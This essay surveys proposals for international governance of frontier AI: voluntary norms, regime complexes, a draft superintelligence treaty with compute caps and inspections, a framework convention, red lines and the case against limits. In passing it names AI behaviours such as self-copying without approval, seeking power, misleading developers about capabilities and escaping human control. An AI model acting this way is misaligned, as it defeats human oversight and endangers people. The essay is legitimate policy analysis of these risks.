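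The United States began an experiment of this kind in June 2026. Executive Order 14409 asks companies to submit unreleased frontier models to the government up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners, and it forbids any mandatory licence. The Federation of American Scientists calls the order a textbook example of soft law. Officials should learn from it how long a useful test takes and what access they need, which they would need to know before negotiating inspections with another country. But a company can decline to submit an alarming model, so officials may learn least about the most important systems.

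International standards bodies do similar work. In March 2025 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, adopted a standard for benchmarking foundation models, the general-purpose systems that companies build their products on. Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations bring the world together on AI* credits China with seeing that governance happens in such bodies when treaties are not an option. A state-backed Chinese academy leads the effort to turn the standard into a working system of tests. States would find it hard to agree on limits without a common test, even though the test itself sets none.

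### Several bodies instead of one agency

In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI proposed an international agency for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the UN secretary-general supported the idea. Less than a year later, according to Carnegie, the search for a single institution had faded. Carnegie instead expected a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with different members and purposes, none of which has authority over the rest. Climate policy already works this way, through a framework treaty, the IPCC, several funds, the G20 and a network of cities.

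Carnegie gives three reasons why a regime complex would suit AI. Governments need to do several unrelated things at once, such as improving their scientific understanding, spreading access to the technology and regulating its military uses, and one agency would struggle to do them all. Membership can vary with the task, so a small group of capable countries can move quickly on one problem while the whole UN discusses another. And a regime complex can begin work without a treaty.

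The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards and audits how countries apply them, and its members are expected to bar airlines that break the rules from their airspace. But it deals with one industry, and a single agency for AI would have to cover many. Carnegie compares AI to electricity, which affects every industry, and would rather teach existing organisations about AI. The World Health Organization, for example, has begun to write standards for AI in medicine, and the IAEA is working on the use of AI in nuclear power.

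American behaviour supports the argument that voluntary bodies are easier to form. The United States refused to sign the statement of the Paris AI summit in 2025 but endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in 2026. Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads* explains that Washington thought the Paris text might open the way to supranational constraints, while the New Delhi text was strictly voluntary. A demand for binding terms in New Delhi would probably have kept the leading AI power from joining. But if the United States joined because it expected no binding rules to follow, its endorsement is poor evidence that voluntary steps will lead to them.

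The arrangement has other drawbacks, which Carnegie acknowledges. Nobody coordinates the parts, so they can duplicate each other's work or leave gaps, and a country that dislikes one body can turn to another or set up a rival. The gaps are particularly worrying for frontier AI, because states could have good rules for AI in hospitals, aircraft and power stations and still have none for the laboratory building the most capable system. In October 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024) listed many initiatives, including the Asilomar principles, and judged that they worked more as a patchwork of guiding principles than as binding regulation.

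### Rules that would have aged badly

The fourth argument is that early rules would have fitted the technology poorly. Ord said in his talk that about five years earlier, the leading work towards AGI had been on agents that learned to win games by trial and error. By 2024 it was on language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing and are not inherently agents. A treaty written in 2019 around the game-playing agents that then worried experts might not have covered ChatGPT.

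Limits on computing power could also have become outdated. In May 2025 Ord discussed an example on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit. A preview of OpenAI's o3 model had solved about 80 per cent of a set of visual puzzles, compared with roughly 20 per cent for the earlier o1. But OpenAI had let it use about a thousand times as much computation on each puzzle, and had also trained it on similar ones. A treaty that capped only the computation used in training would not have limited whatever part of the gain came from the extra computation on each puzzle. ICT4Peace (2026), a foundation that works on technology and conflict, adds that rules based on computing power assume AI infrastructure will stay civilian, identifiable and stable, while armed forces are already bringing commercial data centres into their operations.

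This argument is the weakest of the four, because binding rules do not have to be rigid. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, lets its parties speed up the cuts it requires without ratifying a new treaty. Ord still likes computing limits. In 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, he said they were easier to write into law and to inspect than a ban on AI systems that help to improve AI. The danger of bad early rules is a poor reason to have no binding rules, though it does justify allowing for revision and perhaps keeping technical details out of the main text.

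### Eleven norms in eleven years

The main objection to the gradual view is that norms take decades to develop, while AI changes within months. The UN talks on how states should behave in cyberspace show how slow the process can be. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an Indian Express opinion article by an adviser on defence and technology, describes the history of those talks.

The UN first convened a group of government experts on cyberspace in 2004, and the group took about a decade to establish that international law applies there. In 2015 it agreed on eleven voluntary norms, which the General Assembly endorsed. Under these norms, for instance, states should not attack each other's critical infrastructure or knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful attacks, and they should help each other when asked. The next round of talks broke down over self-defence and the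 laws of war. In 2018 the General Assembly created two parallel groups, one sponsored by Russia and open to every member, the other backed by the United States. Both reaffirmed the eleven norms in 2021. A permanent UN body has since taken over, and the norms are still not binding.

The norms also did not prevent serious attacks. In December 2015, five months after the experts' report, hackers cut off electricity to parts of Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, and Russia had belonged to the group that wrote the norms. The Indian Express still considers the norms worthwhile because they gave states a common language and a habit of consulting each other. Those benefits are real but modest after more than twenty years.

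If talks on AI moved at the same pace, starting from the 2023 Bletchley summit, states would agree on their first norms in 2034 and still have nothing binding in 2045. Ord's median date for transformative AI, which he defines as systems capable of taking over the world if they wanted to, is 2038. Less than four years after the release of ChatGPT, he was already discussing an AI system that had disproved a famous conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős.

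States agreed on broad principles for AI much faster than they did for cyberspace, and by early 2024 Carnegie thought the high-level principles were relatively settled. But the cyber talks stalled after states had agreed on norms, when they had to agree on how the law applied to them. Quick agreement on principles does not show that AI talks would get past that point.

Southeast Asia has had a similar experience on a smaller scale. Its regional organisation, ASEAN, adopted a voluntary guide to AI in 2024 and a roadmap in 2025. Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026) reports uneven adoption, with Singapore well ahead of Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, and calls for binding rules. But it attributes the gap partly to a lack of money and skills, which a binding agreement would not supply by itself.

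### Ord's view since 2024

Ord has become less satisfied with gradual progress. In the 2025 interview he said that the conversation begun at Bletchley had "petered out a bit", and that policy debates had shrunk to details such as how to implement a computing threshold. He wanted scientists to discuss a moratorium on AI beyond human level, following the example of biologists who had agreed not to clone people. He gave the moratorium a 5 to 10 per cent chance of working and thought it would probably have to become the basis for regulation. He also doubted that the United States and China were in a prisoner's dilemma, because he thought the evidence showed that pushing ahead was in neither country's interest.

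By July 2026, Ord wanted a moratorium on superintelligence and a verifiable agreement between the United States and China, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, 2026). He had moved from hoping for treaties eventually to asking for limits at the highest of the five levels of coordination, though he still gives norms a large role. He argues that researchers could clone people or try to engineer superior ones, but almost none do, mainly because they have come to think it wrong rather than because inspectors watch every laboratory. This comparison has the same weakness as Russell's comparison with gene editing, because the incentives to break a rule on AI are larger, as Ord conceded in 2025.

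Ord also answers the objection about speed. He compares governments to a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the first group is right and earthworks in case the second is. A treaty that takes years to build can be worth starting even if AI may arrive first, because a project with a 50 per cent chance of coming too late is still the better choice if, when finished in time, it would do ten times as much good as a faster one. This is a sound reason to work on slow projects, but they offer no protection if AI arrives before they are finished.

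MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, proposes a contingency plan in which governments would call a convention at the start of an intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Countries that verifiably paused AI development could send delegates to draft treaties while no country was yet far enough ahead to ignore the others. The Indian Express instead proposes several measures at once: binding national laws where the frontier laboratories operate, agreed capability thresholds that trigger testing, mandatory incident reporting, a scientific panel, and IAEA-style verification for only the most capable systems.

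Both proposals need governments to do much of the technical work before they have the will to sign anything, and that work is the best use of a voluntary stage. Ord said in a 2024 talk that he had expected a visible threat to unite countries, but that unity during the Covid pandemic lasted only a few months before old divisions returned. So negotiators who waited for a frightening AI accident before designing tests and inspections might well run out of time.

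Governments might also get no clear warning. Ord expects leaders to accept limits once existing systems, rather than forecasts, make the danger plain. He thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely but credible, and if five years of progress came in one year, the smaller accidents that would otherwise have persuaded governments to act might never happen.

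## The case for a binding treaty on frontier AI

Some advocates want enforceable limits before anyone builds a dangerous system because they worry that governments may get no clear warning. Tegmark and Russell now both hold versions of this view, although neither asked for limits on frontier AI in his book.

### From a pause to a prohibition

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Tegmark and Russell. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and asked governments to impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly. No leading laboratory stopped and no government stepped in. That July Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced an AI company of his own.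 The letter was a hard test of voluntary restraint, because companies would have had to give up their most valuable work at once with no assurance that their rivals would stop too, but restraint in a real emergency would require the same.

Russell also looked for agreement between Chinese and Western scientists as a co-convener of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed several red lines, meaning uses or capabilities that an agreement would forbid. They wrote that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek undue power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its makers about its ability to do these things. These red lines are closer to rules than anything in *Human Compatible*, though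 an inspector would still have to decide what counts as seeking undue power.

In *Avoiding the Cliff of Uncontrollable AI*, an interview on The Trajectory podcast, Russell compared the race to a prisoner's dilemma and argued that governments must set enforceable red lines. The comparison makes enforcement more important than it was in his book, which described racing as a disaster even for the winner. But he also discussed starting with principles every country can accept and leaving harder questions for later, so he is closer to the gradual view than his call for enforcement might suggest.

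In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter and more demanding statement, which Russell also signed. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Unlike the months-long pause requested in the 2023 letter, the proposed ban had no end date, and it put the burden of proof on developers.

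Tegmark has also kept up his older campaign against autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to two more years of talks on a possible accord, without committing to binding rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes his complaint that states were content to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". The outcome is discouraging for supporters of a frontier AI treaty, because Tegmark had thought a weapons ban was in the great powers' own interest.

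Some of the people who build frontier AI have also called for restraint. In July 2026, staff at AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about the pace of development. Like the Asilomar principles, it did not commit the signatories' employers to anything. In September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing models, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). The lawyers Koh and Walton (2026) had already argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that such warnings were a reason for urgent work on international law.

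### Why promises might not hold

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument for a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to escape human control.

Supporters of a treaty point out that the people leading the AI race already say it is dangerous. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part because the race would go on without him. A voluntary commitment is too weak whether or not these leaders mean what they say. If they do, more evidence of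 the danger will not stop them, because they lack assurance about their rivals. If they privately think the danger is small, they are in the small-danger case from the first section, where only a penalty works.

A single country cannot solve the problem by stopping. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, somebody else might reach the same point in a couple of years.

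They also think that waiting makes an agreement harder to enforce. Chips spread to more places every year, and governments that recognise their military value may begin to hide them. Once somebody has trained a dangerous system, inspectors would have to control everyone who runs a copy, as well as the large training sites.

How heavy a burden this argument justifies depends on the size of the danger. Scher and colleagues reason from a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, which they consider unacceptable. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38 per cent of the researchers who responded gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at everything, so most gave a lower figure. Somebody who puts the chance at 1 per cent might still want a treaty, but would probably not accept one as burdensome as Scher and colleagues propose.

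### A treaty in fifteen articles

Scher and colleagues presented a short version of their proposal at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The full version contains the text of a treaty and commentary on each article.

Under Article I, no party may develop superintelligence or let anyone in its territory do so. The treaty defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce such a system, so in practice the treaty limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a system.

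| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Advance report, approved methods only, written consent of American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden |
| More than 10^23 operations of further training on an older system | Forbidden |

The limit on training compute needs no definition of safety, so it avoids the problem that stopped Russell in 2019. It is also stricter than it may look. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, three times what the treaty would allow. Companies could keep running their existing systems but could not build bigger ones, with exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. The proposal compares these restrictions with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the great powers scrap dozens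 of warships.

To enforce the limit, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would have to be in a declared building open to inspectors. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Sixteen H100s would take a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

The most controversial articles restrict research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as the design of more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but think the computing limit would not last without them. By their estimate, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a training run of 10^22 operations could match what 10^24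 achieves today, and nobody would have to report it. Eventually home computers would be enough. Scher and colleagues would rather restrict the work of thousands of specialists than try to monitor everyone's computer.

### Who would be in charge

The United States and China would hold most of the power. They would be the only initial members of an Executive Council that would make decisions by consensus and could amend the treaty for all member countries. A technical body under the council would track chips and check training runs day to day. The treaty would also closely regulate AI training in other countries. For example, a French university that wanted to train a general language model on 16 chips for two weeks would need written consent from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site.

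Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects who leads in AI and that a small council can change the rules quickly. They expect other countries to join because they understand the danger or want access to chips, and they allow for sanctions against those that do not. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear plants. These are reasonable answers about power but not about legitimacy. France or India would have to let two rival powers change its obligations without its consent, and its parliament would probably refuse unless badly frightened.

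The authors do not expect anyone to sign the full treaty soon. They sketch one possible path in six stages:

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on vital infrastructure.
2. Their officials open secure channels, exchange confidential information about their most important systems every year, and warn each other before large training runs.
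3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work on controlling superintelligence and on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The treaty's first two stages consist of talks, shared facts and voluntary commitments, which is also where the gradualists would begin. The treaty's supporters and the gradualists disagree about whether to set the end goal in advance and how much time there is to reach it.

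### Refusing and leaving

A country that stayed outside the treaty could not normally buy AI chips, or the machines that make them, from members. It might also face sanctions and visa bans. Article XII would let any member sabotage the country's project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. The attacker would have to explain itself publicly, stop once the threat had gone and annex no territory. The other members would agree not to treat the attack as aggression.

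Leaving the treaty would be almost as hard as refusing it. A member would have to give 12 months' notice and, before it left, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Article XII would still apply to it afterwards. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb, and Scher and colleagues want to prevent a similar exit from the AI treaty.

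The precedents cited for the use of force include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In these cases, strong states attacked a weaker one that had no nuclear weapons. The threat of force would be far less credible against the United States or China, which might respond to an air strike by going to war. The council is supposed to review each attack, but it decides by consensus, so it could never condemn either of its founding members. The treaty would depend on the United States and China each continuing to believe that racing to build AI is worse than holding back.

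The proposal acknowledges the treaty's drawbacks. The world would go without the benefits of more capable AI, perhaps for decades. The United States would give up its lead, industry and financial markets would lose money, inspections might expose secrets, and governments might abuse their new powers. The proposal also acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

### What inspectors could count

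The treaty is enforceable only if cheating is hard to hide, which depends on how many chips the cheater uses. The table gives Scher and colleagues' estimates of how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the forbidden threshold, and how soon after the treaty took effect governments could expect to have registered those clusters.

| H100 chips | Time to 10^24 operations | Registered by |
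|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

The largest sites are easy to find. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can detect its power lines and waste heat. Intelligence services can probably find clusters of about 10,000 chips. The authors are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Article V of their text gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, but their estimates in the appendix allow two years for the smallest.

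Inspectors could also follow new chips from the factory, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips, their memory and the machines that print them. Older chips are a bigger problem. The authors think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If the Chinese government gathered 10,000 of them at a secret site, a training run there could cross the threshold in little more than a day. The treaty gives a country five days to answer a complaint, so the run could be over before it replied.

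Crossing the threshold would not produce a superintelligence, however, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set it low as a safety margin. A run a thousand times larger would take the same hidden site more than three years, which would give spies and informers much longer to find it. The margin shrinks as methods improve, so the computing limit depends on the research ban. That ban is the hardest part to verify, since a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI without attracting attention.

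Inspection can change what a country does even if it misses many cheats. In the middling-danger example, A races because it puts the chance that B will be careful at 40 per cent. Suppose inspectors who catch a racing B seven times in ten, and never accuse a careful one, find nothing. In 100 such situations, B would be careful in 40 and would race undetected in 18, so the chance that B is careful rises to 40 in 58, or 69 per cent. A now expects 1.9 points from care and 1.7 from speed, so it chooses care. In this example, catching just over a third of cheats would be enough to change A's choice.

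In the small-danger example, only a penalty works, and it must be larger if inspectors miss some cheats. The penalty times the chance of detection must exceed half a point, so if inspectors catch one cheat in four, the penalty must exceed 2 points.

Both calculations assume that states can act on what they discover, and that an undetected cheat does only moderate harm. If one hidden project could cause human extinction, a regime that misses three cheats in ten is much less reassuring, though it may still be better than an open race.

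### Secrecy, cheating and abuse of power

A common objection to inspections is that they would expose military and commercial secrets, because a developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data to get approval for a medium-sized training run. Scher and colleagues reply that inspectors could read the material on site without taking copies. At sensitive sites, they could rely more on instruments that measure power, heat and network traffic. Nuclear inspectors already keep such secrets, and International Atomic Energy Agency staff face criminal penalties for leaks. The ban would also make the secrets less valuable, because developers could use only approved methods and would have no new frontier model to protect. The reply is less convincing for armed forces, because a military data centre would be a natural place to cheat and the treaty would give foreign inspectors less access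 to the most sensitive sites.

Others expect states to cheat, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. One reply is that a large secret project would need many chips and many people, any of whom might talk. The leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff between them, and perhaps a few hundred people are critical to building frontier systems. The treaty offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Many AI researchers fear the technology themselves, which may make them readier to inform than most weapons scientists. But a whistleblower would need to leave the country or at least get a message out, which is much harder for someone in a closed military programme.

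The treaty also has a serious weakness that its authors do not address. A surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that convention's council vote to stop it. Even if inspectors never got in, a refusal would be informative, since an innocent country has less reason to object, and each country's spies would keep looking.

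The third objection is that the treaty would help governments oppress people. It would concentrate computing power in monitored buildings, and officials would interview researchers and track their jobs. Tegmark's 1984 scenario, with its ban on some kinds of AI research, shows where this might lead. Scher and colleagues accept the risk but think the race is more dangerous to freedom, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict the publication of nuclear research, and that narrow legal powers and public reporting would limit abuse.

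This is a good reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is distant or impossible would see governments gaining real surveillance powers now in exchange for protection from a tyranny that may never come. The safeguards would also depend on national courts and parliaments, which are weakest in the countries where abuse is most likely.

### A framework first, limits later

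Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, propose a binding agreement that more countries might sign. States would first adopt a convention containing shared aims, principles and a procedure for further talks. They would then negotiate separate protocols on particular problems, and each state could decide which to join. The first protocol would deal with catastrophic risks, and would sort AI systems into four tiers:

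- **Negligible risk.** Countries regulate these systems as they like.
- **Manageable risk.** Developers and users need a licence that meets common international standards.
- **Tolerable risk.** Only a joint international laboratory may build and run these systems.
- **Unacceptable risk.** Nobody may build them until better safety methods exist.

A political council would set the boundaries, with advice from a scientific commission. An agency would monitor compliance, and a tribunal would settle disputes. If AI advanced slowly and researchers learned to control it, most systems would fall into the lower tiers and the protocol would hardly restrict anyone. If capabilities advanced faster than safety, the same rules would become very strict, with no need for a new treaty. The main difference from the draft by Scher and colleagues is the joint laboratory. Their draft would ban all work above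 its threshold except for approved purposes.

Someone would have to decide which tier a system belongs in. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest looking at the risks that other industries accept. Regulators typically require the chance of severe damage to a nuclear reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 a year. AI has no comparable record of failures, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that methods of assessing its risks are at an early stage. They would use the most cautious of the reasonable estimates until the science improves. That is prudent, but governments would argue over which estimates are reasonable, whereas they could count computing operations straight away.

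Framework conventions have a mixed record. States agreed on one for the ozone layer in 1985 and added the Montreal Protocol, with binding cuts, two years later. The climate convention dates from 1992, but its first protocol with binding targets did not enter into force until 2005, and the United States never ratified it. Frontier AI has few producers, as in the ozone case, but they would have to give up more, as in the climate case. The ozone negotiators could also count on substitutes for the banned chemicals. The greatest risk is that every country joins the convention while the leading developers stay out of the protocol. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let a core group begin without the rest, but they say the protocol must eventually apply to everyone.

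### Red lines by the end of 2026

A third approach is to ban a few things that nearly everyone already rejects. On 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and Russell's centre at Berkeley launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026* names among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI.

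The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. It left governments to choose the lines. *Global call for AI red lines*, an encyclopedia article, lists possible red lines, including autonomous weapons, systems that copy themselves and the use of AI in nuclear warfare.

Leaving the lines open made it easier to gather signatures from people who disagree about the details, but postponed the hardest part, which is settling those details. Some lines would be much easier to enforce than others. A tester can check whether a model can copy itself to another computer, but countries would mostly have to trust each other's promises to keep AI out of nuclear command, because those systems are some of the most secret in the world.

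Governments were not close to meeting the deadline. On 24 November 2026, five weeks before the deadline, the UN secretary-general was still asking for safeguards, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). His new timetable would end in late 2027.

### Markets as leverage

Countries without a leading AI company cannot stop a training run in the United States or China, but they can decide which companies may do business with their citizens. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to exclude AI companies that fail basic safety requirements. He also asks for licences before development and before release, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause serious harm, and a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Governments could do all of this through national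 law without waiting for a treaty.

The idea is most promising for middle powers, countries with large economies but little control over frontier AI. Together, they could set one safety test and close their markets to any company that failed it. In September 2026, the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and 19 other governments and institutions showed interest in common rules by issuing a non-binding call, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. Lost sales would be the kind of penalty that can make care the better choice in the small-danger example, and neither the United States nor China would have to agree to it.

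This would also hurt the middle powers, since their own firms would lose access to the best systems whenever a company refused the test. The company's home government might also retaliate against them, so each would be tempted to leave the group and keep its access. And because a test at the point of sale comes after training, a company could keep a dangerous system in its own laboratory and use it to build the next one without selling anything abroad. The threat would work on a company that needs foreign customers this year, but much less well on one that expects superintelligence to be worth more than all its present markets combined.

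## The case against global limits

The United States has already warned other governments against using their markets to discipline its AI companies. At the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he was troubled by reports that some governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology firms. He added that America "cannot and will not accept that", according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025).

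Opponents of international limits make three independent arguments. Some think limits would slow economic growth and give a rival the lead in AI. Others think nobody could check whether countries were complying. Others fear the power of whoever enforced the limits.

### Growth and the American lead

Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He said the future of AI "will be won by building" (The Washington Times, 2025). He argued that restricting AI now would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations" and would unfairly help established companies. As an example, he said that small firms face endless compliance costs under Europe's privacy law and that some simply block European users. He expected more than half of the roughly $700 billion spent on AI in 2028 to go to the United States, and credited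 the country's open regulatory environment.

Vance said that safety concerns would not all "go out the window" (Daily Signal, 2025), and he called for international regimes that foster AI instead of strangling it. But he refused to sign the summit's final statement (Deseret News, 2025). The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a case for permissionless innovation, the principle that developers should not need approval before building something new.

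On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, which he renamed superintelligence. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, reports that Trump compared people who warn about AI to those who had made dire climate predictions. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He supported international dialogue but wanted each country to legislate for its own people. Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026) adds that he saw no reason to pause development, because the United States was already taking steps to keep it safe.

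On 19 November Trump repeated the point to Asian and Pacific leaders at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, chaired by President Xi Jinping of China. The Daily Jagran (2026) quotes him as calling the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management. He then said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI".

The argument's central point is sound, because a common ceiling hurts the leader more than anyone else. If the United States and China agreed to build nothing more capable than today's best American system, American companies would have to stop at once, while Chinese companies could keep working until they caught up. Scher and colleagues estimate the American lead at about six months, so that would not take long. The United States would also lose whatever medicines, products and military advantages the next systems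 would have brought.

How much a limit would slow growth depends on what it forbids. Companies could keep using existing systems under a cap on new training, and much of the economic gain from AI may come from that use. Vance's worry about start-ups and graduate students applies to a rule as strict as the one Scher and colleagues propose, which would cover anyone with more than 16 advanced chips. It is a weak objection to a limit that affected only the few companies able to spend billions of dollars on a training run.

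By comparing warnings about AI with climate predictions, Trump questions the record of the people who give them. But some of those people also build AI, such as the company heads who appealed to the United Nations (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). One could suspect them of wanting rules that would keep newcomers out, as Vance's remark about established companies suggests. But the UN also had a scientific report that found a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm, and Trump's comparison does not address that finding.

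### Whether a faster race is safer

Some opponents of slowing down argue from safety instead of growth. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a set of papers commissioned by RAND and Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, contains opposing views on this. Sarah Kreps argues that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because governments don't know how far their rivals have got and may miscalculate. On this view, a faster and more open race would shorten that period and give everyone similar expectations, and a treaty that slowed progress without clearing up the uncertainty could make war more likely.

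Miles Brundage thinks the speed itself is the danger, because the consequences of cutting corners will get worse as companies' systems become more capable. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, but those conditions conflict because a company or country that expects to win has good reasons to hide its progress. An agreement to share information about capabilities would reduce the uncertainty that worries Kreps without requiring anyone to speed up.

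### What a leader needs from its rival

A government that wants to lead still benefits from its rival's restraint. In the two-developer example, if A races, it always does better when B is careful. With no risk of catastrophe, B's restraint is worth 2 points to A, the difference between 4 and 2. It is worth 2.5 points with the small or middling danger and 4 points with the great danger, because a second racer makes a catastrophe more likely and A would suffer from it too. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a superintelligence, a six-month lead in their own systems would not keep Americans safe.

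The United States can try to get that restraint without offering any of its own. Its export controls are an attempt to slow China down by limiting its supply of chips. But Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two other contributors to the Perry World House and RAND papers, think such measures will not prevent rough technological parity, and cite the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek. If they are right, the United States will eventually have to bargain, and the most obvious thing it can offer is to accept limits too.

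American officials have partly accepted this. Two days before Trump's speech to the General Assembly, his ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, said that the country could not "put a throttle on our innovators". In the same interview, according to Yeni Şafak's *US envoy warns against AI 'throttle' amid China rivalry*, he supported narrow guardrails with China on the spread of algorithms, on nuclear weapons systems and on human oversight of military command. These guardrails would constrain some uses of AI but not its development. That makes sense if the main danger is misuse by an army or a terrorist, but it would not help with a system that escaped its developer's control before anyone used it.

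Talk of winning may also make the race more dangerous for the country in front. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and that whoever won superintelligence would win. Karl Mueller, in another of the RAND papers, shares Katzke and Futerman's worry that a country which fears a decisive defeat might attack first. He notes that China might instead be content to follow closely and copy, in which case an attack would defeat its purpose. Because the danger depends so much on what leaders believe, he advises the country in front not to exaggerate the military power of AGI, and to talk to its rival about reducing risks.

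### Software in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe make the most careful argument that arms control cannot work for AI. They ask whether outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely it is used in the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Warships are easy to tell from merchant ships, so inspectors can count them. Nuclear technology has both civilian and military uses, but it is used in few areas and has its own buildings, so an inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

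AI does badly on both questions, which puts it in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control. The same software can manage a supply chain or an army's logistics. A network of farm drones could be retrained for reconnaissance, perhaps within hours. To verify that a state was complying, inspectors would need to see its algorithms, training data and plans for using them. No state would show a rival so much, because it would expose military weaknesses and trade secrets. Kreps and colleagues broadly agree that traditional arms control suits AGI poorly.

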